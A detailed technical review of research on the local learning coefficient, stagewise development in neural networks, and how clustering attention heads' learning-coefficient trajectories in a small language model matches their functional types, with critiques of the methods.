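The theoretical reason to expect rises comes from Bayesian learning, in which a learner spreads its belief over many possible weights and updates it as data arrive. For a region of weights with loss $L$ and learning coefficient $\lambda$, the belief in that region depends mainly on

$$F = nL + \lambda\log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of data points. The learner favours the region with the lowest $F$. Because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, simplicity matters most when data are scarce and accuracy matters most when they are plentiful.

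Suppose that solution A has a loss of 3.00 and an LLC of 50, and solution B has a loss of 2.99 and an LLC of 100. With 10,000 data points, $F$ is 30,461 for A and 30,821 for B, so learning favors A. With 100,000 data points, $F$ is 300,576 for A and 300,151 for B, so learning favors B. The switch from A to B happens at about 54,500 data points, causing the loss to drop and the LLC to jump.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended this argument to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, which is how far the network's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They predicted that regret would fall in sudden steps and that the LLC would rise at each one.

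They tested this with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse's strategy went through three phases, which the researchers identified from its choice of moves and not from the LLC. These are the average LLC estimates over 25 networks:

| Phase | Strategy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
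|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The prediction held, and the differences were large compared with the spread between networks. But in the second half of phase 3, the LLC gradually fell in every run even though the mouse's strategy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think the network was finding a simpler way to represent the same strategy.

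### What a rise or a fall can mean

Researchers usually take a rise in the LLC to mean that the weights hold more information, because it takes more bits to specify them precisely enough. The mouse experiment supports this interpretation well, because each later strategy depends on more of what the mouse can see and the phases were defined without the LLC. The language model supports it less firmly, because LM2 and LM4 each involve several changes and nobody has shown which of them raised the LLC.

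A fall in the LLC is supposed to mean that the network's computation has become simpler. Wang and colleagues compare it to the pruning of connections in a developing brain, but they avoid calling it "forgetting" because the term is too vague. The sorting network is the best evidence for this interpretation because its weights show the simplification. In the regression model, the mechanism is plausible but unproven. For the mouse, the main evidence that the network became simpler is the fall in the LLC itself.

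LM3 doesn't fit either reading neatly, because the network gains previous-token heads while its LLC falls. The network may be adding one structure while simplifying others, with the whole-network LLC reflecting only the net effect. If so, a lot of development could occur even while the LLC stays flat.

If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, then $F$ is lower for it at every $n$, and a Bayesian learner would never have preferred the earlier one. The formula for $F$ therefore can't explain why ordinary training goes through the earlier solution first. The explanation must depend on how training moves through the weights, which the formula leaves out. Hoogland and colleagues describe a full theoretical account of the stages in which the LLC falls as an open problem.

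Estimation error could also explain some falls. Cai's calculation implies that a checkpoint on a steeper slope gets a lower estimate, so the estimate could dip when the loss temporarily steepens, even if the network hasn't become simpler. But estimation error can't easily explain the fall in the sorting network, which coincides with a visible change in the heads.

### A trend that unrelated heads may share

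Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of the whole language model on many kinds of text, including children's stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, several human languages and computer code. All the curves except the one for code resembled "vertically shifted copies" of the original curve. For example, the model needed more precisely set weights for mathematics abstracts than for economics abstracts, but both curves rose and fell at about the same times. The code curve showed the development of induction more strongly.

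If such different texts give curves of nearly the same shape, much of that shape probably reflects the general progress of training. This matters for comparing components because the curves of single heads may contain the same trend. The LLC of one head also depends on the rest of the network, and Wang and colleagues report that the heads' curves are similar at first and diverge later.

A shared trend can make heads look alike even when everything specific to them is different. Here is an invented example:

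| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trend | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Head A | 11 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 21 |
| Head B | 9 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 19 |

Whenever head A is above the trend, head B is below it by the same amount. Their curves still have a correlation of 0.89, but subtracting the trend changes it to −1.

A high correlation between two induction heads is therefore weak evidence that induction heads develop alike. It would be stronger evidence if it were clearly higher than the correlation between an induction head and, say, a multigram head. Subtracting the average curve of all the heads would help, but most heads in this model are multigram heads, so the average mostly describes them. The other heads could then look similar just because they all differ from the multigram heads.

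### Stages matched to events afterwards

The most serious objection to the five stages is that Hoogland and colleagues first divided up the training run and then looked for changes that matched the stages. A language model is always learning something, and researchers can measure it in many ways, so someone who cut the run at arbitrary points might also find an interesting change in most of the pieces.

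The objection is stronger for some stages than for others. The model stops predicting from the current token alone very close to the first boundary, which would be a surprising coincidence if the two were unrelated. The induction circuit fits its stages more loosely. Some first-layer heads already attend more to the previous token in LM2, and the scores of the two heads that eventually become previous-token heads rise through both LM3 and LM4. The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time scale and the tolerance for a plateau. In three of the five seeds, LM5 split into further stages.

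Hoogland and colleagues reported finding no changes to match LM5 or the last stage of the regression model, which counts in the method's favour because it suggests they didn't accept just any change as a match. In the regression model, two standard measures of the loss's curvature detected only one of the four boundaries, so the LLC boundaries aren't simply points where every measure changes direction. Although their title uses the word "drives", Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure.

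A successful prediction would answer the objection better than more matches. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for falsifiable claims in their survey of research on the inner workings of networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Elliott and colleagues' prediction meets that standard, because the LLC could have stayed flat or fallen when the mouse changed its strategy. But it concerns only the direction of the change, and earlier studies had already seen such rises in other kinds of network. The grokking paper's formula correctly predicted how the final LLC depends on the size of the network and the task, but it doesn't predict how the LLC changes before reaching that value.

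None of these studies used an LLC curve to forecast when a particular structure would form in a new run. The stages recur at similar times across seeds, so anyone who had seen one run could predict that induction heads will form somewhere after step 8,500 without estimating an LLC. A good test would therefore need to change the learning rate or the training text enough to shift the timing, set the rules for finding stage boundaries beforehand, and check whether forecasts based on the LLC match the new timing better than those based on the step count or the loss.

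## Grouping sixteen attention heads by their learning-coefficient trajectories

Wang and colleagues estimated a separate LLC curve for each of the sixteen heads in their two-layer language model, because the LLC of a whole network can't show whether its heads develop alike. They also worked out what each head does at the end of training, without using the curves. Their main finding is that grouping the heads by curve agrees with grouping them by function.

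### The network and the cost of the curves

This is the model whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into five stages. It learned from a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of varied text. Each of its roughly 50,000 training steps used 100 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 5 billion tokens. Its tokenizer has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, a tenth of the usual size for its kind, so it splits many ordinary words into several tokens. Some of the sequences that the heads memorise are therefore just spellings. One head, for example, learned to complete "Fitzgerald" and "transactions".

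Wang and colleagues ran four sampling chains of 200 draws each to get one point on one head's curve. Sixteen heads therefore need 12,800 updates per checkpoint, about a quarter of the number that trained the model. This amount of computation matters because the researchers hope that such curves may eventually replace detailed analysis of each head. Checking an attention pattern takes far less computation, so the curves would have to show something that the pattern doesn't to be worth computing.

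The study first appeared in October 2024 and then at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. The conference version keeps the main experiment and adds an estimate of the compute required and a test on a larger model.

### Typing the heads without the curves

Wang and colleagues typed each head from the 1,000 tokens that suffered most when they ablated it. A program compared each token with four templates, in this order, and stopped at the first match:

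1. **Induction.** The token completes a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text, and the head attends most to a position that the induction circuit would use.
2. **Bracket matching.** The token closes something that an earlier token opened. Quotation marks count as brackets, and so do pairs such as "neither" and "nor".
3. **Sequence with a gap.** The token completes an entry on a prepared list, such as "prevent … from".
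4. **Unbroken sequence.** The stretch of text from the most-attended token to the predicted one turns up for at least two of the affected tokens.

The order matters because a token can fit more than one template. A closing bracket also completes a sequence with a gap, but the program always counts it as bracket matching. The third template covers only the sequences the researchers listed, and they say they probably missed quite a few.

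These templates can't separate previous-token heads from induction heads, because ablating either kind disrupts induction. Induction patterns accounted for 85.8% of the affected tokens for one previous-token head, 58.7% for the other, and only 48.1% for each of the two induction heads. The researchers used attention scores to tell the two types apart and also identified the current-token head by its attention.

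The table lists all sixteen heads as layer:head, with both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer.

| Head | Type | What the most affected tokens involve |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Multigram | Set phrases with prepositions |
| 0:1 | Previous-token | Proper nouns |
| 0:2 | Multigram | Set phrases, text after a closing parenthesis |
| 0:3 | Multigram | Set phrases |
| 0:4 | Previous-token | Dates, runs of spaces |
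| 0:5 | Current-token | Mixed |
| 0:6 | Multigram | Set phrases, text after a quotation |
| 0:7 | Multigram (brackets) | Nested brackets, starts of sentences |
| 1:0 | Multigram | Numbers, prices, "years ago" |
| 1:1 | Multigram | Proper nouns, "more … than" |
| 1:2 | Multigram | Dates, starts of sentences |
| 1:3 | Multigram (brackets) | "Neither … nor", questions, abbreviations |
| 1:4 | Multigram | News phrases, "prevent … from" |
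| 1:5 | Multigram (brackets) | Brackets and quotation marks |
| 1:6 | Induction | Repeats with punctuation and symbols |
| 1:7 | Induction | Repeats in ordinary language |

Some of the finer labels were close calls. Head 1:3 counts as a bracket head because bracket patterns explained 43.2% of its tokens, while sequences with gaps explained 32.6%. The choice between them doesn't affect the four main types, since the head would be a multigram head either way.

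A bigger limitation is that the labels are based on extreme cases. The researchers searched 100,000 text samples containing up to 102 million tokens, so the 1,000 most affected tokens are about one in 100,000. A head could have a different, milder effect on most text, and the table would not show it.

The heads' type labels are fairly but not completely independent of their LLC curves. Ablation and the LLC both measure how the loss responds to disturbing a head, although ablation disturbs its output and LLC sampling disturbs its weights. Wang and colleagues describe the LLC as a kind of ablation. But the labels depend on which tokens the model predicts worse and where the head attends, and an LLC estimate doesn't include either fact. The earlier worry that a curve might already contain the label therefore doesn't apply here.

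### Curves that start together and separate

As the sixteen curves diverge during training, those for heads of the same type in the same layer tend to stay together. According to Wang and colleagues, curves within a group share their scale, shape and turning points, so the heads resemble each other throughout training, not just at the end. Co-author Jesse Hoogland called these patterns "developmental signatures" when Filan (2024) interviewed him for *38.2*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research.

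To check this impression, the researchers grouped the curves using K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts curves so that each is close to the average of its group. They treated the two layers separately and chose the number of groups by eye. The resulting groups matched the head types exactly. In the first layer, the three groups were the two previous-token heads, the current-token head, and the five multigram heads. In the second layer, one group contained the two induction heads and the other contained the six multigram heads.

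The evidence that heads with the same specific function develop alike comes from only two pairs, one of previous-token heads and one of induction heads. There is only one current-token head, so its curve can show that it differs from other types but not that current-token heads develop alike. There are more multigram heads, but their functions vary more.

Sorting each layer separately also made the task easier. All the previous-token heads are in the first layer and all the induction heads are in the second, so the algorithm never had to separate the two types. If they had followed identical curves, as in the hypothetical network with four heads of each, the published groups would have been the same. The results therefore show that we can identify a head's type from its curve if we also know its layer. We always know the layer, so this hardly reduces the method's practical value, but it is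 a weaker result than identifying the type from the curve alone.

A head's type doesn't fully determine its trajectory either, because multigram heads develop differently in the two layers. Hoogland told Filan that heads in the first layer seem to memorise sequences faster than those in the second. When Wang and colleagues used a one-layer transformer's predictions as the data, so that the estimates mostly reflected simple sequences, the LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall during stage LM3 in the first layer but kept rising in the second. The researchers link the difference to a circuit in which multigram heads in the two layers work together.

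### Memorised sequences and the final value

To help interpret the height of each head's curve, Wang and colleagues counted the different sequences, including bracket patterns, among the head's 1,000 most affected tokens and compared the count with its LLC at the end of training. Heads with more sequences had higher LLCs. The squared correlation was 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second, so a straight line accounts for about four-fifths of the variation between heads in each layer.

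In the second layer of this network, heads with low LLC values tend to follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, while heads with high values store long lists of phrases. The definition of the LLC doesn't guarantee that a head with a low value follows a simple rule. But a list plausibly needs more precisely set weights, since each entry adds another constraint.

However, the evidence is thin. The researchers describe the correlation as holding for multigram heads, and there are only five of these in the first layer and six in the second. If the two quantities were unrelated, a correlation this strong in either direction would still turn up about one time in twenty with five heads and one time in seventy with six. Chance is a less likely explanation because the correlation appears in both layers.

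The count is also a rough measure of memorisation, because it covers only the most affected tokens. It measures how varied a head's most important sequences are, rather than how many sequences the head has stored. A head that had memorised thousands of phrases but mattered greatly for only ten of them would get a low count. Heads that specialise in gapped sequences missing from the prepared list will also seem to have memorised less than they have.

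The correlation has a second possible explanation. With the researchers' strong localisation, the estimate also depends on how steeply the loss rises when a head's weights change, so a head that matters more to the loss could get a higher value even if it stored no more information. The researchers' results give this some support, because ranking the heads by final LLC gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how much the loss rises when each head's output is replaced with its output on an unrelated text. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that has memorised many useful phrases probably matters more to the loss, but we can't tell from the correlation which one is responsible for the height of the curves.

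In the October 2024 version, Wang and colleagues wrote that they could not "confidently" cluster the heads without seeing how the values changed over training. The conference version drops the word "confidently". The claim is plausible because bracket heads and induction heads both tend to finish low, so final values alone might not separate them. But neither version reports running the same algorithm on only the final values to see which heads it misplaces. Final values carry a lot of information, so without this test we don't know how much of the agreement with the types comes from them and how much from the changes during training.

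### Two induction heads, alike and not alike

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, are the best case for studying what it means to develop alike, because their shared label refers to a specific function. On ordinary text, their weight-refined LLCs are nearly identical at the end of training, and K-means groups their curves together.

Wang and colleagues then estimated the same heads' LLCs on computer code from GitHub. As they expected, the induction heads had higher LLCs on code than on ordinary text, and the multigram heads in the same layer had lower ones. The two induction heads' trajectories also separated, with 1:6 ending clearly higher than 1:7.

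This suggested that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition that are common in code. To check, the researchers looked at the tokens that the model predicted worst without each head. Those for 1:6 more often involved punctuation, special characters and other syntax. The LLC was useful here because it led the researchers to a difference they couldn't see with the automatic templates, which gave both heads the same 48.1% share of induction patterns. The check would be more convincing if someone who didn't know which head was which had counted the syntactic tokens for both, because it is easy to find suitable examples among a thousand.

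The heads also form at different times. On code, the curve of 1:7 reaches its steepest point and its peak several thousand steps before that of 1:6. To confirm the delay without using the LLC, the researchers used the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, which falls as induction heads form. They measured it with one induction head removed, so that any remaining improvement due to induction had to come from the other:

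- With 1:7 removed, the drop in this score coincided with the peak in the code curve of 1:6.
- With 1:6 removed, the drop coincided with the peak in the code curve of 1:7.
- With both heads in place, the drop ended at about the time of the peak in a code curve estimated for the two heads' weights together.

This is good evidence that the delay is real, because the score and the LLC are very different measurements. The delay of several thousand steps is also a substantial part of stage LM4, the 8,500-step period in which induction develops.

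Whether the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, develop similarly depends on the kind of similarity. They reach nearly the same final level on ordinary text but not on code. Their trajectories seem broadly similar in shape, in that both rise as induction develops and look different from those of the multigram heads, but their timing differs by a few thousand steps. K-means still groups them because this delay is apparently a smaller difference than the one between induction and multigram heads. When k-means makes five groups in the second layer, it usually separates the two induction heads.

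Whether two heads have the same function also depends on how finely the function is described. At a coarse level, both heads do induction and develop along the curve of an induction head, but at a finer level they handle different material and develop at different times. This fits the researchers' conclusion that heads that compute differently develop differently, but it also makes that conclusion hard to refute. No two heads do exactly the same thing, so anyone who finds a difference between two curves can probably find a difference in function to match. Testing the conclusion would require specifying in advance how large a difference in the curves a given difference in function should produce. The code result comes closest to such a test, because the researchers inferred the specialisation of 1:6 from its curve and then checked it, but they did this for only one pair of heads.

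Two heads can matter most for different kinds of text and still be grouped together. K-means puts the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 together at the level of the main types, although 0:1 matters most for proper nouns and 0:4 for dates and runs of spaces.

### Multigram heads as a leftover category

Wang and colleagues count every head that fits no other type as a multigram head, so eleven of the sixteen heads share that label partly because they don't fit the other types. Nobody has shown that these eleven have the same function, so it is odd to say that a shared function makes them develop alike.

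The exact match between the K-means groups and the head types depends on choosing one reasonable classification over another. Bracket patterns explain nearly all of head 1:5's affected tokens, and closing the most recent open bracket is a rule rather than a memorised phrase. The researchers also group bracket matching with induction as a simple algorithm when they discuss the final values of the curves. If they had sorted the second layer into heads that follow rules and heads that memorise, the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5 would have belonged with the two induction heads, and the K-means groups would have misplaced two of the eight heads.

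The researchers' partial answer is that the leftover category isn't completely arbitrary, because removing these heads mostly damages memorised sequences, broadly defined. They also report that when K-means is set to form four groups in the second layer, 1:3 and 1:5 pair together. The curves therefore contain some information about function within the category, which would be surprising if it were just a mixture of unrelated heads. The researchers admit that the other pairs formed at this level don't correspond to an obvious difference in the tokens affected.

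A simpler interpretation is that most heads follow a common course of development, and a few depart from it when they take on a specialised role in attention. Multigram heads would then have similar curves because they stayed on the common course. This would explain why such varied heads are grouped together, and it fits the finding that curves for the whole network have nearly the same shape on very different texts. Under this interpretation, we could use the second-layer curves to tell whether a head has become an induction head, but not to learn much about what it does if it hasn't.

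One way to test this would be to compare heads within the multigram group. If pairs that handle similar tokens also had more similar curves than other pairs, the link between function and development would extend beyond the departures from the trend. The first layer has ten pairs of multigram heads and the second has fifteen, so even this one network could provide some evidence.

### Labels from the last checkpoint

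The labels describe the heads at step 50,000, but the curves cover all of training. Wang and colleagues repeated their ablation analysis at step 8,500 and found that the heads that later became previous-token, current-token and induction heads were helping to predict simple memorised sequences. So for part of training, these heads were doing much the same job as the multigram heads.

At step 8,500, head 0:0 spread its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, but by the end of training it was an ordinary multigram head. Its curve differs from those of the other first-layer multigram heads during the first three stages, and the researchers suggest that its early role may be the reason. If so, the curve reflects what the head was doing at the time. But K-means still grouped 0:0 with the other multigram heads, so you can't tell from its group that it developed differently.

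Such changes also occur in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied twelve language models and found that many heads begin as induction heads and later become function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. Labeling these heads only by their function at the last checkpoint would omit their earlier role as induction heads.

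Labeling the heads at many checkpoints would be more informative, because it would show whether their curves separate before or after their functions do. If the curves separate first, researchers could use them to forecast what a head will become; otherwise, other methods could already have detected the change by the time it appears in the curves. Wang and colleagues had labels for two checkpoints but compared the groups only with the final labels, so their result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

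### Eight heads in each layer

Even with so few heads, the match between groups and types would be unlikely to arise by chance. There are 168 ways to divide one layer's eight heads into groups of five, two and one, and 28 ways to choose two of the other layer's eight heads. If the group sizes were fixed and the heads were assigned at random, the probability that both layers would match the types is 1 in 4,704.

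This calculation understates the probability of a chance match, because the researchers tried several algorithms and numbers of groups and chose among them after looking at the results. According to the conference paper's list of contributions, the same person also led the classification of the heads and did the clustering, so knowledge of the types could have influenced the choice of groups. But even if this freedom made a match ten times as likely, the chance would be only about 1 in 470, so luck is not a good explanation for the agreement in this network.

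The small number of heads is a bigger problem for generalising. Wang and colleagues note that the standard scores for judging a clustering seem unreliable with only eight curves per layer, and they checked whether their groups held up in three further training runs. The original run has only two induction heads, so there is only one pair to compare. From that pair we know that two induction heads can have similar curves, but not how much induction heads usually vary. Without knowing that, we can't say how different a new head's curve would have to be before we should doubt that it is an induction head.

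## How the clustering choices affect the groups

Wang and colleagues got their exact match between groups and head types from one algorithm, with one number of groups for each layer. Their appendix also reports three other methods, and they ran all four with two to five groups. The induction heads in the second layer usually form a group of their own whatever the method. The first layer's groups are less stable, and only two of the four methods reproduce its head types. One of those two, k-means, did so by stopping at a grouping that isn't the best by its own criterion.

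### K-means and Ward's method

K-means treats a curve measured at $T$ checkpoints as a list of $T$ numbers. The researcher chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick $k$ starting centres, each of which is itself a curve.
2. Put every head's curve in the group with the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the curves in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no curve changes group.

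These steps reduce the total scatter within the groups,

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x\in S_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2,$$

where $S_j$ is the $j$th group and $\mu_j$ is its average curve. K-means can get stuck at a grouping that no further round improves, even though a different grouping would have a lower $W$. Where it ends up depends on the starting centres. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the guide to one of the software libraries that Wang and colleagues used, describes a way of starting with centres that are far apart, which makes bad results less likely. With only eight curves, one could avoid the problem completely. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups and 966 ways to divide them into three, so a computer could try them all.

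Ward's hierarchical clustering works from the bottom up. Every curve starts in its own group, and at each step the algorithm merges the two groups whose merger adds least to $W$. Merging groups $S$ and $T$ adds

$$\frac{|S|\,|T|}{|S|+|T|}\,\lVert \mu_S-\mu_T\rVert^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of curves in $S$. Merging continues until $k$ groups are left, so the three-group result always comes from the four-group result by a single merger. Ward's method and ordinary k-means both try to keep $W$ small. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

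### Euclidean, time-warping and shape-based distance

The formulas above use Euclidean distance, which compares two curves checkpoint by checkpoint:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-y_t)^2}.$$

*Rock the KASBA* (2024), a paper on clustering time series, notes that standard k-means treats a series as ordinary tabular data. Euclidean k-means therefore ignores the order of the values that a head's LLC took during training. Shuffling the checkpoints in the same way for every head would leave all the distances and groups unchanged.

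Dynamic time warping (DTW) does use the order. It matches each checkpoint of one curve with one or more checkpoints of the other, without ever going backwards, and looks for the cheapest such matching. tslearn's *Dynamic Time Warping*, from the guide to the other library that Wang and colleagues used, computes it with the rule

$$C(i,j) = (x_i-y_j)^2 + \min\{C(i-1,j),\ C(i,j-1),\ C(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

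Here $C(i,j)$ is the smallest total squared difference from matching the first $i$ checkpoints of $x$ with the first $j$ of $y$, and the distance is $\sqrt{C(T,T)}$. When k-means uses this distance in tslearn's *Time Series Clustering*, it also computes each centre by averaging warped curves.

Shape-based distance slides one curve past the other as a whole and keeps the best match:

$$\mathrm{SBD}(x,y) = 1-\max_s \frac{\sum_t x_t\,y_{t+s}}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

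Values that slide off the end count as zero. Dividing by the two lengths removes differences in scale. Researchers usually subtract each curve's average beforehand to remove differences in level as well.

Three invented curves with four checkpoints each are enough to show the differences. Let $A = (0,1,0,0)$, $B = (0,0,1,0)$ and $C = (0,0.5,0,0)$, so that $B$ is $A$ delayed by one checkpoint and $C$ is $A$ at half the height. Without subtracting averages, the distances are:

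| Pair | Euclidean | Time warping | Shape-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B and C | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0 |

Splitting A, B and C into two groups would pair A with C under Euclidean distance, which responds to both level and timing. Time warping would pair A with B, because it mostly ignores timing but still responds to level. Shape-based distance would not separate the three, because it ignores both scale and a uniform delay.

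*Fuzzy c-Shape* (2016), which proposes a shape-based clustering method, says that Euclidean distance can't be used for series with time shifts. That is too strong for attention heads, because a delay may be what a researcher wants to detect. For example, a distance that ignores timing can't test whether induction heads form at the same time.

Shape-based distance also works less well on curves that settle at a high level, as LLC curves do, than on blips that return to zero. Of the three invented heads compared earlier, one had a curve that jumped, another had the same curve delayed by 10,000 steps, and the third had a steady ramp. Euclidean distance put the jump closer to the ramp than to its own delayed copy. Time warping corrects this, giving the jump a distance of 0 from the copy and 3.3 from the ramp. Shape-based distance still puts the jump closer to the ramp (0.07) than to the copy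 (0.21), because sliding the copy back into place leaves a gap at the end that counts as zeros, while the original is still at 6. Subtracting the averages first narrows the difference (to 0.22 for the ramp and 0.26 for the copy) but doesn't reverse it.

No clustering method is best in general. *A Benchmark Study on Time Series Clustering* (2020) compared eight popular methods on 112 datasets and found similar performance overall, but large differences from one dataset to another. A researcher who tries several methods on a single small dataset and then picks one can therefore greatly affect which groups are reported.

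### The curves that went into the clustering

The main text describes the groups as clusters of the heads' weight-refined LLC curves. According to the appendix, Wang and colleagues joined two curves for each head end to end, one estimated on ordinary text and one on computer code. For Euclidean distance, this means

$$d^2 = d^2_{\text{text}} + d^2_{\text{code}},$$

so a difference on code counts as much as an equal difference on ordinary text.

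Using code as well as ordinary text helps to separate the induction heads, because code raises their LLCs and lowers those of the multigram heads in the same layer. The code curves don't contain the type labels, so comparing the groups with the types is still meaningful. But the comparison tests trajectories on two kinds of text, one of which distinguishes induction heads especially well, and the groups might be less clear with ordinary text alone.

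Joining the curves also causes problems for the other two distances. Time warping can match the end of one head's text curve with the start of another's code curve, although the two are 50,000 training steps apart, and sliding has a similar problem. This may be why shape-based k-means did best for Wang and colleagues when they fitted it to the ordinary-text curves alone.

They also tried standardising the curves, which means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and found that it made little difference. How informative this is depends on which mean and standard deviation they used. Standardising each head's curve separately removes its level and scale, so any groups that remain must reflect shape or timing. Using one mean and one standard deviation for all the heads multiplies every Euclidean distance by the same factor, which can't change the groups. The appendix describes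 the calculation as "across steps and possibly heads", which could mean either. If standardising each curve separately left the groups intact, that would be some of the best evidence that heads of one type have more in common than a similar level.

The trend that all heads may share is less of a problem for k-means than it is for correlations. Subtracting the same curve from every head leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, because

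$$(x-m)-(y-m)=x-y.$$

Adding or removing a shared trend of this kind doesn't change the Euclidean groups. However, heads might follow the trend in proportion to their size, with one head rising by 10 where another rises by 20. K-means would then group the heads by size, and subtracting the average curve would not prevent this. Two heads could end up in the same group without sharing anything specific to their function.

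### Splits in the second layer

These are the groups in the second layer, with heads numbered within the layer. Heads 6 and 7 are the induction heads, and heads 3 and 5 are the bracket heads.

| Number of groups | Euclidean k-means and Ward | Time-warping k-means | Shape-based k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 7 / 0 1 2 3 4 5 | 3 5 6 7 / 0 1 2 4 | 6 7 / 0 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 3 | 6 7 / 0 4 / 1 2 3 5 | 6 7 / 0 1 4 / 2 3 5 | 6 7 / 0 4 / 1 2 3 5 |
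| 4 | 6 7 / 0 4 / 1 2 / 3 5 | 6 7 / 0 4 / 1 2 / 3 5 | 6 7 / 0 4 / 1 2 3 / 5 |
| 5 | 6 / 7 / 0 4 / 1 2 / 3 5 | 6 / 7 / 0 4 / 1 2 / 3 5 | 6 7 / 0 4 / 1 3 / 2 / 5 |

The induction heads form their own group in 12 of the 16 results, counting k-means and Ward separately. Wang and colleagues describe the clustering in this layer as "extremely consistent", which is mostly fair.

The main exception is time warping with two groups, which puts the bracket heads with the induction heads. This matches the alternative classification into heads that follow a rule and heads that memorise, so if that classification were used, the exact match would have come from time warping instead of Euclidean k-means. Keeping the induction heads alone fits the curves only slightly better. Going by a quality score that Wang and colleagues print beside each grouping, it leaves 30% of the total scatter within the groups,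 compared with 35% when the bracket heads join them.

With five groups, Euclidean k-means, Ward's method and time warping all separate the two induction heads, but shape-based k-means keeps them together. If the heads differed only in timing, time warping should have kept them together too. A difference in level is the more likely reason, probably on code, where head 1:6 ends higher. Their curves seem most alike in shape, which fits the heads forming several thousand steps apart.

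The splits among the multigram heads are harder to interpret. Pairing the bracket heads makes sense, but shape-based k-means doesn't do it. Heads 1:1 and 1:2 both help to predict the spaces and line breaks between sentences and the tokens that follow them, but 1:0 and 1:4 are repeatedly paired without an obvious shared function. Heads can evidently have similar curves for reasons that the list of most affected tokens doesn't show, and the same could be true of heads that do share a label.

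### Splits in the first layer

In the first layer, the previous-token heads are 1 and 4, the current-token head is 5, and the rest are multigram heads.

| Number of groups | Euclidean k-means | Ward | Time-warping k-means | Shape-based k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 4 5 / 0 2 3 6 7 | 1 4 5 / 0 2 3 6 7 | 1 4 5 / 0 2 3 6 7 | 1 4 5 / 0 2 3 6 7 |
| 3 | 1 4 / 5 / 0 2 3 6 7 | 1 4 5 / 0 2 3 / 6 7 | 1 4 5 / 0 2 3 / 6 7 | 1 4 / 5 / 0 2 3 6 7 |
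| 4 | 1 4 / 5 / 0 2 3 / 6 7 | 1 4 / 5 / 0 2 3 / 6 7 | 1 5 / 4 / 0 2 3 / 6 7 | 1 4 / 5 / 0 2 3 6 / 7 |
| 5 | 1 4 / 5 / 0 2 3 / 6 / 7 | 1 4 / 5 / 0 / 2 3 / 6 7 | 1 / 4 / 5 / 0 2 3 / 6 7 | 1 4 / 5 / 0 3 6 / 2 / 7 |

The appendix describes these results differently. It says that with two groups, head 0:0 is grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads instead of the other multigram heads, and that with three groups, either 0:0 or the current-token head splits off, depending on the method. If this were right, no method would match the types with three groups, and the main text's claim that the clusters coincide with the types would be false for the first layer.

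The group lists in the figures contradict this description. In those lists, every method puts 0:0 with other multigram heads at two, three and four groups, and only Ward's method with five groups separates it. The figures are probably right, because they agree with the main text and with another part of the appendix, which notes that 0:0's curve resembles those of the other multigram heads but is higher. The description may be left over from an earlier round of the analysis. If so, the placement of 0:0 changed with some detail of the analysis, which is a reason not to rely on that placement too heavily.

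The figures show a different problem with the three-group k-means result. Euclidean k-means and Ward's method find the same four groups, and each method's three-group result can be reached by merging two of them. Ward's method merged the current-token head with the previous-token heads, while the k-means result would require merging the two groups of multigram heads. Ward's method always chooses the merger that adds least to $W$, so its three groups must have less scatter than those from k-means. Since k-means is meant to minimise scatter, it must have stopped at a local minimum, and a run from better starting centres could have found Ward's grouping or a better one.

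Calculated from the printed quality scores, Ward's three groups leave 11% of the total scatter within them, while the k-means groups leave 19%. The gap is large because the multigram heads' curves are so spread out that dividing them in two removes 13% of the total scatter, whereas separating the current-token head from the previous-token heads removes only 5%. The three-group solution with the least scatter within groups therefore does not match the head types, and the exact match that the main text reports for Euclidean k-means is partly luck in the first layer.

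The results better support a weaker claim, that the curves distinguish the types of head. All four methods first separate the heads with a specialised attention pattern from the multigram heads. With four groups, Euclidean k-means, Ward's method and shape-based k-means never put two types in the same group, although they also divide the multigram heads. The curves therefore contain at least one other difference that is bigger than the one between a current-token head and a previous-token head. It isn't clear what this difference is. Heads 0:6 and 0:7 both deal with text around quotation marks or brackets, but so does 0:2, which is usually in the other group.

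With four groups, only time warping, which allows for stretches in time, puts heads of different types together. It pairs previous-token head 0:1 with the current-token head and leaves the other previous-token head, 0:4, on its own. The other three methods group the two previous-token heads together.

### How many groups there should be

K-means always returns $k$ groups, so researchers often compare values of $k$ using scores that don't use labels. Wang and colleagues computed three such scores.

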